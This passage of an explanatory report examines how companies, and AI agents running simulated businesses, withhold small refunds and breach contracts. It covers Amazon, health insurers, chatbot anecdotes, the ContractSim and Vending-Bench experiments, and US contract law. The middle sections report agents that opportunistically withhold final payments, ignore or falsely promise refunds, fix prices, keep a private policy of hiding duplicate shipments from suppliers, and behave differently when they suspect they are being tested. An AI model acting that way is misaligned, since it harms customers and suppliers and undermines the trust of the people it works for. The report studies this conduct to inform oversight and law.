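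The same method would work for small breaches. A researcher or regulator could take a random sample of cancellations from a company's records and check which later charges the contract allowed. They could then follow the wrongly charged accounts for a year, without contacting anyone, to see who complained, how often the company refused, and whom it repaid. If the company wrongly charged 2 percent of the people who cancelled, a sample of 10,000 cancellations would contain about 200 victims, enough to estimate the claim rate to within about 7 percentage points. A company that handles cancellations through an AI agent might have most of the records needed in one place. The study would still miss anyone whose cancellation the company never recorded.

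## What companies' automated systems have done with small obligations

Lawsuits and government investigations have made some companies' records public. The best-documented cases involve older software that applied the same rules to everybody, and they cover cancellations, refunds, tips and insurance claims. Judges have ruled on few of the facts, so most of the details are still allegations. Amazon settled three of the cases without admitting wrongdoing.

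### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's subscription for faster delivery and online video, and costs $139 a year in the United States. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. The first allegation isn't really about breach of contract, since someone who never agreed to subscribe has no contract for Amazon to breach. The second is close to the example of the subscriber whose cancellation the company ignores, except that Amazon allegedly stopped people before they had finished cancelling.

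According to the complaint, as VICE's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* describes it, customers who wanted to cancel Prime had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's poem about a long war. The news site Insider had earlier obtained internal documents showing that cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced the process. Some of the people who stayed probably changed their minds, so the figure doesn't show how many kept paying against their will. Amazon simplified the process in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

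Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon collected customers' billing details before telling them all the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). He left the main question, whether cancelling was simple enough, to a jury. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that customers who clicked a button marked "End Membership" still had to confirm three times that they wanted to leave. Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, three days after the trial began, so no court ever decided the question.

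Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that 35 million customers lost money, so the refunds would average about $43 per customer. It also quotes a remark from Amazon's internal documents that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* prints Amazon's full statement, in which the company said that it and its executives had always followed the law.

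By 9 September 2026 Amazon had issued more than $845 million in refunds, but customers had accepted only about $235.5 million, or 28 percent, according to court records described in IBTimes UK's *Amazon $2.5B FTC Settlement*. Some of the other payments may still have been within the 60 days people have to accept them. But people cash 67 percent of the refund checks that the FTC mails without requiring an application. The first refunds went automatically to people who had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Some of them presumably never knew they were paying for Prime, and may not have believed that Amazon owed them anything.

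A revised court order will make Amazon pay more by raising the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and making many more people eligible. If customers have accepted less than $1 billion by the end of March 2027, Amazon must divide the shortfall among people who accepted an earlier payment, so customers who never accepted one will get none of it.

### Returns that Amazon did not refund

A lawsuit filed in 2023 is closer to the headphones example. It alleged that Amazon had failed to refund customers who returned goods in line with its policies. In some cases, Amazon allegedly refunded customers and then charged them again for items it had already received, according to *$1 Billion Amazon Returns Open Class Action Settlement*.

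The two sides filed a settlement on 23 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Settles Refund Class Row in Deal Valued at $1 Billion* (2026) reports that it includes about $600 million in refunds for individual returns and a separate fund of more than $300 million. According to Storyboard18's *Amazon to pay $309.5 million consumer fund in settlement over product returns*, Amazon had already paid about $570 million of the refunds, still owed $34 million, and can't take back any part of the fund that customers leave unclaimed. The court filings also value better monitoring and clearer notices to customers at more than $360 million, but nobody receives that as money.

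The settlement covers American customers who have returned something or asked for a refund since September 2017, if Amazon paid them late, too little or nothing, or wrongly charged them again. According to court documents quoted in ClassAction.org's *Amazon to Pay $309.5M to End Class Action Lawsuit Over Return Policies*, everyone will probably recover their full loss, with interest. Amazon will use its own records to find some of these customers and pay them without a claim. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in February 2026 (Gendron, 2026, *$309.5M Amazon Return Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval*).

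Amazon denies wrongdoing. It said a 2025 internal review found "a small subset of returns" for which it had issued a refund but the payment had not gone through (Tom's Guide, *Amazon will pay $309 million to settle return policy lawsuit*). It also said that in other cases it had been unable to check that the customer had sent back the right item.

Even a small subset of Amazon's returns can be a very large number. If the average unpaid refund was $50, $570 million would cover more than 11 million returns. It isn't clear how many of these customers had complained, but any who did evidently still hadn't received their refunds. Some had waited years, and the review that identified the unpaid refunds came two years after the lawsuit.

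### Tips that drivers did not receive

Amazon also settled a case about small sums it owed to drivers in its Flex programme, who deliver parcels in their own cars. It had promised them $18 to $25 an hour plus all their tips. In a 2021 complaint, the FTC alleged that Amazon secretly began counting tips towards the promised hourly rate in late 2016. If Amazon had promised a driver $18 for an hour in which customers tipped her $6, it would pay only $12, and she would get $18 instead of $24. Amazon allegedly set the lower rates it paid in each area using data on how much customers there tended to tip.

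The FTC said that hundreds of drivers complained and that Amazon replied with form emails saying they still received all their tips. Amazon changed the system in August 2019, after it learned of the FTC's investigation. It disagreed that it had reported drivers' pay unclearly, but agreed to pay $61.7 million, the full amount the FTC said it had withheld. The FTC sent most of this to about 140,000 drivers, who got an average of $422 each. The hundreds who had complained were fewer than 1% of that number.

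The settlement also barred Amazon from misrepresenting drivers' pay and from changing how it uses their tips without their consent. But Amazon repaid only what it had allegedly kept, in some cases more than four years later and without interest. A company that expected this outcome would risk only legal fees and damage to its reputation by withholding tips, and would keep the money whenever nobody investigated.

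### Software that reviews insurance claims

Someone who is old or seriously ill may find it as hard to appeal a denied insurance claim as to pursue a $30 refund, even though the claim is often much larger. In two lawsuits from 2023, patients accuse the American health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna of relying on that difficulty.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients with Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that the US government funds mainly for people over 65, allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to overrule doctors and stop paying too early. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. UnitedHealth says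 it uses the program only as a guide.

According to the complaint, more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all denials. The 0.2 percent also looks too low for these patients. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve care in advance in 2023, leaving about 88 percent unchallenged. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

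NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* reports that a US Senate committee found claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of this kind of care. Insurers may have been catching more unnecessary care, though a high reversal rate makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the patients' claims but let them continue to sue for breach of contract and bad faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The two sides were still arguing about damages in August 2026. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue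 that everyone in the group paid too much for insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny claims. This resembles Knobler's point that customers overpay when a promise is worth less than they think. The argument might also spare the patients from proving which denials were wrong.

Cigna's program, PxDx, checks a patient's treatment and diagnosis against a list of approved combinations. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many of these claims were for tests costing a few hundred dollars. ProPublica also found an internal estimate that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that report is right, Cigna had a forecast of how many people would appeal when it decided which tests to put on the list.

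Cigna replied that PxDx is used for only a small subset of services and was not used for the claims in the lawsuit, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge later accepted that argument for three of the patients, finding that they lacked standing (the right to sue) over PxDx denials. A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, and *Joint Stipulation* (2026) lists two who remain. No court has decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

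A denial letter doesn't necessarily reveal whether a doctor or a program made the decision, so a patient may have to sue before she can find out whether she is making the right claim. Those three patients had this problem, and other customers who are refused are likely to have it too.

### Refusals by chatbots

Few documented cases involve customer-service agents built on language models, and the examples from 2026 are mostly anecdotes. In July, a customer in India said he spent 20 minutes trying to get a refund of ₹820 (about $9) from a chatbot that kept saying it understood his concern. He thought the company had designed it to outlast him. The Hindustan Times reported his account in *'AI won'* but said it had not verified it.

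The writer Kate Lindsay tells a similar story about a birdfeeder accessory in *There is no honor fighting with a customer service bot*. The shop's website promised a refund on returns within 60 days, but an employee or bot called "Sofija" kept refusing, however often Lindsay quoted the policy. Lindsay admits she can't be certain that Sofija was a bot. A badly trained employee with a script might have answered the same way.

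Complaints to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), which collects complaints about North American companies, that mentioned AI or automation rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 33,809 in 2025, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). More than 90 percent of the reviews that mentioned AI were negative. These figures don't measure how many people failed to get a refund they were owed. Companies were also using more AI each year, and satisfied customers rarely write to the BBB. Many of the complaints were about being unable to reach a person. From January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect such customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

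In the best-known court case about a chatbot and a refund, the chatbot offered more than the company's policy allowed. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). A company that has lost such a case has a reason to make its chatbot more cautious about promising money, and a cautious chatbot may also refuse refunds that are due.

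The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that agents are paying what companies owe. Amazon's unpaid refunds went back to 2017, but the lawsuit over them didn't begin until 2023. If many companies' agents had started wrongly refusing small refunds in 2025, there might be little more than anecdotes by now.

### Mistakes and fraud controls

Amazon's explanation of the unpaid refunds is plausible. A company that handles a huge number of returns will have some payments that fail, and it can't believe everyone who says they sent something back. Charging a customer again can also be legitimate. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Agrees to Settle Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Incorrect Denials of Refunds*, Amazon argued that customers had agreed to be charged again if they failed to return a product in time. Without that rule, people could collect a refund and keep the goods.

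Even an honest mistake can last a long time because it saves the company money. Suppose a payment system makes 100 errors a week, half overpaying customers and half underpaying them. The company's accountants find the overpayments within a week, but the underpayments take a year to correct. At any moment, about 50 overpayments and 2,600 underpayments will be uncorrected, so the company will hold a good deal of its customers' money even though nobody decided to cheat them.

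It is therefore more useful to ask how a company treats its errors than whether it intended them. A company could compare how quickly it corrects errors in its favour and errors against it, or check a sample of its refusals. If appeals keep overturning a particular kind of refusal and the company changes nothing, it becomes harder to believe that those refusals are mistakes. Amazon eventually looked for its unpaid refunds and paid most of them before the settlement, which counts in its favour, though it was already facing a lawsuit.

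The other cases fit this explanation less well. Somebody designed the Prime cancellation pages, and the dispute was over whether the pages informed customers or wore them down. If the FTC was right about Flex, Amazon changed the pay formula on purpose and then told drivers that it hadn't. The insurers had a legitimate reason to check claims, since paying for unnecessary care raises everybody's premiums. Any judgment of their conduct depends heavily on how many of the unchallenged denials were correct, which nobody outside the companies can easily find out.

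### Choosing whom to refuse

All this software sorted cases by type, if at all. PxDx used the combination of treatment and diagnosis, and Flex pay varied with local tipping. nH Predict did make predictions for individual patients, but about how much care each would need. The central allegation in these cases isn't that a program predicted which people would give up and refused them. An AI agent with access to customers' histories could do that, for the reasons given earlier, and it would be harder to catch.

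An investigator could open a Prime account, try to cancel it and count the clicks, knowing that millions of other customers had seen the same pages. An AI agent might let the investigator cancel in one click but ask another customer to confirm four times. Suppose a regulator sends 200 test customers with valid returns to a company that wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. If the company refuses at random, about ten of the test customers won't get a refund. If its agent refuses only people whose past orders suggest that they won't persist, the test customers may all get their money, because their new accounts have no past orders.

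Customers would also find it harder to recognise a pattern by comparing notes, because an agent can give each of them a different reason. Amazon's Flex drivers, by contrast, received recognisably identical form emails.

Internal documents might be less revealing too. The FTC quoted employees who had discussed the problems with Prime, and ProPublica reported Cigna's estimate of how many people would appeal. But if an agent learns by trial and error that certain customers give up, there may be no memo proposing to refuse them. The agent's records could partly make up for this. With the full history of claims, an investigator could look for customers who had equally good cases but got different answers, and check whether the ones the agent refused were the ones least likely to complain.

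## What AI agents do in tests where breach goes unpunished

Companies rarely publish what their agents do with refund requests. Researchers can instead give an agent a simulated business to run and read every message it writes. Two groups did this in 2026, in settings where no victim could sue. The agents often kept money they owed, but how often depended heavily on the model, the task and the instructions.

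### A catering contract without a court

ContractSim is the more tightly controlled of the two experiments. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues built it around a contract between a caterer and a customer who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup (*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, 2026).

The contract runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays an instalment in each of the six odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in each of the five even weeks. The customer has $200 to spend and values each pizza at $12 or $20, depending on the version of the game. The caterer starts with $20 or $40. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may not arrive, and leftover stock spoils. Once the contract is in force, the two sides can't talk, renegotiate or get a refund. Nobody enforces the contract, but either side can stop performing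 if the other does.

Three models took part: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They first negotiated contracts with one another and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. None of these contracts had a clause for when something went wrong, such as a smaller payment after a short delivery. When the researchers warned them that the other side might default, the models added such clauses, but these did little to make the contracts more reliable.

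Sajja and colleagues tested how well three models kept contracts. They generated 180 contracts and had each model play both roles against three simple programs. The first program always keeps the contract if it can, and the second never pays or delivers anything. The third, which is the most informative opponent, keeps the contract until it sees the other side breach. There were 4,860 games in all. The models played 3,240 of them against the programs, and the rest seem to be games between the programs.

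As caterer, the cooperative program plans backwards from the last week. It looks for the most profitable ingredient order that leaves at least a 95 percent chance of making every delivery. It still failed to deliver what it had promised in 2.8 percent of games, which is a rough estimate of how often a careful supplier breaches through bad luck.

### Who breached, and when

Against the cooperative program, the models breached first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90 percent, when it played the customer. It typically paid until the caterer had delivered everything and then withheld the last payment.

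If the customer misses an early payment, the caterer stops delivering. By week 11 the caterer has made its last delivery, so the last payment is the only one the customer can miss without losing a delivery. GPT-5.6 Sol made the promised payment in 83 percent of its turns, so it missed about one payment in each six-payment contract. On average it ended up $22 better off than a customer that paid in full.

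The caterer is then in the same position as the designer who has delivered a logo and is waiting for $250. Withholding the money creates no surplus, so the breach is opportunistic.

As suppliers, the models breached less often, and it didn't always pay.

| Supplier | Games in which it breached first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
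| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| Cooperative program | 2.8% | $49.00 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more money than the program. But when Sajja and colleagues excluded gains from weeks in which the supplier was in breach, all three models earned less than the program, so the two models' higher profits did not come from running the business better.

In one game, Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that losing the payments would be cheaper than performing. Parisi and colleagues would call this a loss-avoiding breach, the kind they consider easier to defend. But it was probably not efficient. The ingredients for a pizza cost at most $8, before any losses in transit, and the customer valued the pizza at $12 or more, so stopping would usually cost the customer more than it saved the caterer.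 Opus 5 owed no damages for the breach.

Some breaches were accidents. Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help sort the agents' written reasoning, and classified 93.6 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6 percent of the suppliers'. They call this analysis preliminary. The difference is plausible, because a customer only has to type in the amount due, while a supplier can order too few tomatoes by mistake.

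Difficult contracts don't explain the breaches either. A careful supplier's chance of being able to fulfil the contract ranged from 55 to 95 percent, but the models breached about as often when the contract was easy as when it was hard. Clauses that let the supplier substitute one dish for another, or make up a shortfall later, did little to reduce breaches. Breach was also common in versions about hotel cleaning and AI hosting, with sums 100 and 1,000 times as large, so the results don't depend on the story being about pizza or the sums being small.

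The models were fairly good at protecting themselves. When they faced the program that never performs, they stopped performing too in at least 89.5 percent of the games where they had the chance. As a supplier, Opus 5 was the slowest to stop, losing an average of $19.60 on a customer who never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. An agent that buys for a business can often protect itself by withholding its next payment, but a customer waiting for a refund can't, because she has already paid and returned the goods.

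### What instructions changed

Sajja and colleagues told the models to maximise their own profit or utility. They also told the models to perform the contract, but the customer's instructions then added "choosing how much you wish to pay the supplier", which a model could read as permission to pay less than it owed.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with added instructions. One told the model to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that it would never have to. Another told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. With instructions like these, the models breached first in only 2.8 to 13.1 percent of games. An instruction only to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect, which is another sign that most breaches were not failures of planning.

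Keeping the contract cost the models money. When they were customers, their earnings moved closer to the cooperative program's, so most of the loss was money they would otherwise have withheld. Gemini 3.6 Flash still earned more than the program, but only because it kept breaching. As suppliers, the models made much less profit than the program, perhaps because they bought more spare ingredients than they needed.

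One or two sentences removed most of the breaches in these tests, which is encouraging for a company that wants an honest agent. A company that benefits from breach has no such reason to add them. Sajja and colleagues conclude that agents will need institutional incentives to keep their contracts, because otherwise both companies and their agents may favour breach for the extra profit. Law-following AI would take the decision away from the company by building the restriction into the agent.

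The instruction about a repeated game is the more relevant of the two to the enforcement gap, because it only tells the model that a breach might have consequences, without forbidding one. If that changed the models' behavior, they might also respond to real enforcement. But they may have taken the instruction as a hint that the researchers wanted them to keep the contract.

### A year with a vending machine

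*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, sets a longer and messier task. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets the prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers write to ask for refunds. The year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

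Andon Labs told the model that it would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In at least some runs, it also told the model to do whatever it took to maximise that balance.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can write to one another, trade or start price wars. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for this version threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A model in this version is therefore under more pressure than one playing alone, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

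In either version an agent can refuse a refund just by ignoring an email. The customer may write again but can't sue. It's also unclear whether she can do any damage by complaining to others. Andon Labs lists the season, the weather, the day of the week and the price among the things that affect sales, but doesn't mention how the operator has treated earlier customers.

### Refunds, model by model

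Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, promised refunds in the tests that it didn't pay. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the tests, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, showed the model's reasoning about $3.50 it had promised to a customer called Bonnie. It considered telling her that the payment had gone through, but rejected this as dishonest. It then considered not replying, because "she'll probably give up". Next it decided to pay, since answering more emails would cost more than $3.50, but it changed its mind and went back to looking for cheaper suppliers.

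This is close to the calculation in the refund example. Without being told to, Opus 4.6 weighed the money it could keep against the chance that Bonnie would persist and the cost of dealing with her if she did.

In competitive runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and still finished with more money.

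Opus 4.8 seemed to be an improvement. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no cases in which it lied about paying refunds, though a model can leave refunds unpaid without lying about them. When Opus 4.8 refrained from wrongdoing, it usually seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences, whereas earlier models more often gave ethical reasons. This difference matters for small debts because an agent that behaves well only out of fear has little reason to pay a customer who is unlikely to claim.

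Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could "reasonably skip" paying a customer because customers were only part of the simulation. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it would lie to suppliers and fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs warned against reading too much into one evaluation, but speculated that Fable 5 avoided the wrongs that are easiest to detect rather than those that do the most harm. If that is right, an agent like this would be more careful about one large fraud than about 10,000 unpaid refunds.

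The clearest figures are for Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in the summer of 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six competitive runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came first. At one point Opus 5 reasoned that leaving customers' emails unanswered carried no clear penalty and would save money and tokens, the units of text for which developers charge. The models could write to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened.

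TechFeed adds that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, rather than falsely promising refunds as Opus 4.6 had. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. The truces differed from ordinary small debts because they seem to have been mostly about prices. A court would probably not have enforced them, and customers would have gained when a rival broke one.

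In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models. Each played six solo runs, and then all three competed against one another in four games (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

| Model | Average balance, solo | Average balance, competitive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $8,094 |

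Opus 5.5 refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. But Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive runs. Anthropic evidently made the model more careful about price-fixing, which is a well-known crime, but did not get it to pay refunds.

Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice. Without being asked to, it wrote a policy in its notes that it should hide these duplicates from the supplier. A note like that turns one dishonest decision into a rule for every later case.

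Andon Labs doesn't mention refunds in its summary of GPT-6 Sol's misconduct, but the model kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw from sale. A supplier that never sends a bill is similar to the subscriber who doesn't notice the $15 charge, because neither claims the money they are owed. GPT-6 Sol was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, so later GPT models may not match the good record of earlier ones. There seem to be no published refund results yet for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

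### How much refusing was worth

GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds, or about $109 a run, while Opus 5 paid about $1.40 a run. If the two models received similar requests, Opus 5 gained less than $110 a run by refusing them. Even a high estimate of $424 a run would be less than 4 percent of the $11,182 that Opus 5 averaged in solo runs. The margin of error on that average is about $2,100, several times the high estimate. TechRepublic treats the $11,182 as a competitive result, but Andon Labs lists it among the solo scores.

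These sums are small, which weakens the argument that competition forces agents to cheat. In Vending-Bench, models win mainly by finding good suppliers, negotiating well and keeping the machine full. A model that pays every valid refund loses very little, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could pay them and still win. Refunds would matter more to a company that sells headphones and takes back one pair in ten.

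Greed alone is also a weaker explanation for the refusals, because Opus 5 had almost nothing to gain from them. If a developer chose between versions of a model by their final balance, the effect of paying refunds would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The models may have ignored complaints partly because they treated them as unimportant email. Such neglect would harm the customer just as much, but it would be easier to correct than a considered strategy of keeping customers' money.

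An operator with 10,000 machines would hold back more than $1 million a year if each machine kept an extra $108.

The runs also give a rough check on the refund example's assumption that a refusal costs 20 cents. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5. Over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, that comes to about 2 to 16 cents a message, so 20 cents looks about right for a refusal and perhaps a short exchange afterwards.

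### Reasons for caution

The models' instructions may partly explain these results, since it is unsurprising that an agent told that only its bank balance counts keeps the balance high. A company that judges its refund agent on refund costs alone gives it much the same instruction, probably without meaning to. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 paid every refund in a test where Opus 4.7 paid none.

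GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in Vending-Bench, yet it breached in 90 percent of games as a customer in ContractSim. Perhaps a named customer's complaint about a broken snack leads the model to reason about fairness, while an abstract payment schedule leads it to reason about winning. Or the refunds may have been a business decision. Either way, a company can't conclude from one of these tests that a model will generally honour its small debts.

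A deeper problem is that the models often recognize that they are in a simulation. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 recognized this in its test. A model may ignore Bonnie because she doesn't exist, just as someone who bluffs at poker may be honest outside the game. Petersson accepts that models behave differently in simulations. But he also argues, in TechFeed's account, that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

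Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishments the testers might have built in, and it once declined to collude because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". A model that suspects a hidden test might pay refunds that it would refuse in a real shop, so the tests could either understate or overstate misconduct.

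Five days before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two findings may be compatible. An agent that leaves a customer's email unanswered hasn't deceived anybody, so it could easily pass a test for dishonesty even though the customer doesn't get the $3.50 she is owed.

Tests in real businesses would avoid some of these problems. Andon Labs has let models run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, but so far these tests have produced more anecdotes than measurements. One anecdote shows that agents that are bad at checking claims can cost a company money as well as save it. A customer emailed the café to say that he had been given a 99 percent discount, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro explained how to get the barista to apply it.

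Both simulations also leave out most of what keeps real companies honest. They have no courts, regulators or reviews that carry over to the next year, and the threat of lost business that Klein and Leffler describe has little effect. The tests therefore show what agents do when almost nobody can punish them. Real claim rates are low but not zero, and a company with a valuable brand has other reasons to pay.

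Another weakness is that Andon Labs typically ran each model only five or six times. Each run may include many refund requests, but if the model settles on a policy in January and applies it until December, those requests amount to little more than one decision. ContractSim's averages are much more reliable because it has 180 games for each combination of model, role and opponent, though its games are less like a real business.

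### A test that varies the claim rate

Neither experiment varied the chance that a victim would claim, so the results don't show whether an agent keeps money because enforcement is weak or would neglect refunds anyway. The best hints come from ContractSim, where GPT-5.6 Sol usually breached when the supplier could no longer respond, and where mentioning future contracts reduced breaches. A direct test would give the same agent the same job and change only what happens after a refusal.

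Suppose the agent handles $30 refunds for a simulated shop, with the same costs for refusals and claims as in the refund example. The researchers always tell the agent to run the refund desk profitably. They vary the share of refused customers who claim and the award those customers get.

| Refused customers who claim | Award | Shop's average result per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $30 | +$27.80 |
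| 40% | $30 | +$9.80 |
| 80% | $30 | −$10.20 |
| 4% | $750 | −$1.00 |

An agent that aims only for profit, and calculates correctly, would refuse refunds in the first two rows and pay them in the last two. An agent that refuses just as often in every row isn't responding to enforcement, and higher damages are unlikely to change what it does. An agent that meets its principal's obligations would pay the refunds in all four rows.

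The last row would also test the damages multiplier. An agent might pay when 80 percent of customers claim but still refuse when only 4 percent do, even though the larger award makes refusal unprofitable. It would then be responding to the chance of a claim but not to the size of the award. Lawmakers would want to know this before relying on large awards to a few claimants.

Some requests in the test should be invalid, because otherwise an agent that pays everybody would look honest when it was only careless. The researchers could tell some agents the claim rate and leave others to discover it, to see whether agents learn who gives up. They could also give the agent customers' order histories and make customers with one kind of history much less likely to claim. If the agent refused those customers more often, even though their requests were just as valid, it would be choosing whom to refuse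 by how likely they were to claim.

The number of separate runs matters more than the number of requests, since an agent may apply one policy to every request in a run. Fifty runs for each row would probably be enough to distinguish a model that refuses in 50% of its runs from one that refuses in 80%.

Making the shop convincing is harder. One possible method, described by Petersson, is to copy a real business's records into a simulation and replay the same moment many times. Andon Labs tried this after an AI radio presenter played a Nazi marching song that a listener had requested. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 never did. Researchers could do the same with the inbox of a real refund desk, keeping the customers' actual messages and changing only the claim rate. They could then repeat the test with an added instruction to pay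 whatever the shop owes, and see whether the agent still refused more often when fewer customers claimed.

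## Whether rules made for single disputes reach a pattern of small breaches

When an AI agent works in a real business rather than a simulation, customers can sue and regulators can investigate. In the refund example, contract law would treat the headphones company's 100,000 refusals as separate disputes over $30 each. Other rules let customers combine their claims or let a regulator act against the practice as a whole. The company's profit depends mainly on how well those rules work.

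### One customer at a time

A customer who doesn't give up can go to a small claims court, where people sue for modest sums under simple rules, usually without a lawyer. She shows the judge her receipt and the company's return policy. The judge orders the company to pay her $30 plus the court fee, as the law requires.

Suppose 100 of the 4,000 customers who persist decide to sue, each paying a $40 court fee, and all of them win. The company pays them $7,000, made up of the $3,000 it owed them and $4,000 in court fees. It paid them the $3,000 in the earlier example too, so the lawsuits reduce its $2.78 million profit by only $4,000, plus the cost of attending the hearings. It could avoid that cost by not attending and losing by default, and then no judge would hear how its agent works.

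None of the 100 judges has made a mistake. Small claims courts generally award money and don't tell a company how to treat its other customers. A judgment also normally settles only the dispute between the two sides, so the next customer has to prove her case from the beginning.

Higher courts have little more freedom. They generally can't award punitive damages for breach of contract, and even when a customer proves fraud, the US Constitution limits those damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may treat harm to other people as evidence of how bad the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant for that harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss, though it allowed for more when outrageous conduct causes a small loss. A punitive award of $750 over a $30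 refund would need that exception.

### Class actions and class waivers

A class action could deal with all 100,000 refunds at once. If the customers won, the company would owe $3 million and its profit would disappear. Few people claim their share of a settlement, but that might not matter. The company pays the same amount however many people claim, as long as it can't take back unclaimed money.

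Many American companies prevent this with a class waiver, a contract term by which a customer gives up the right to join others in one lawsuit or arbitration. In the leading case, *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued over $30.22 in sales tax they had to pay on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California's courts would not enforce class waivers in many consumer contracts, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides such state rules. Justice Breyer, dissenting, quoted Posner's remark that only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30.

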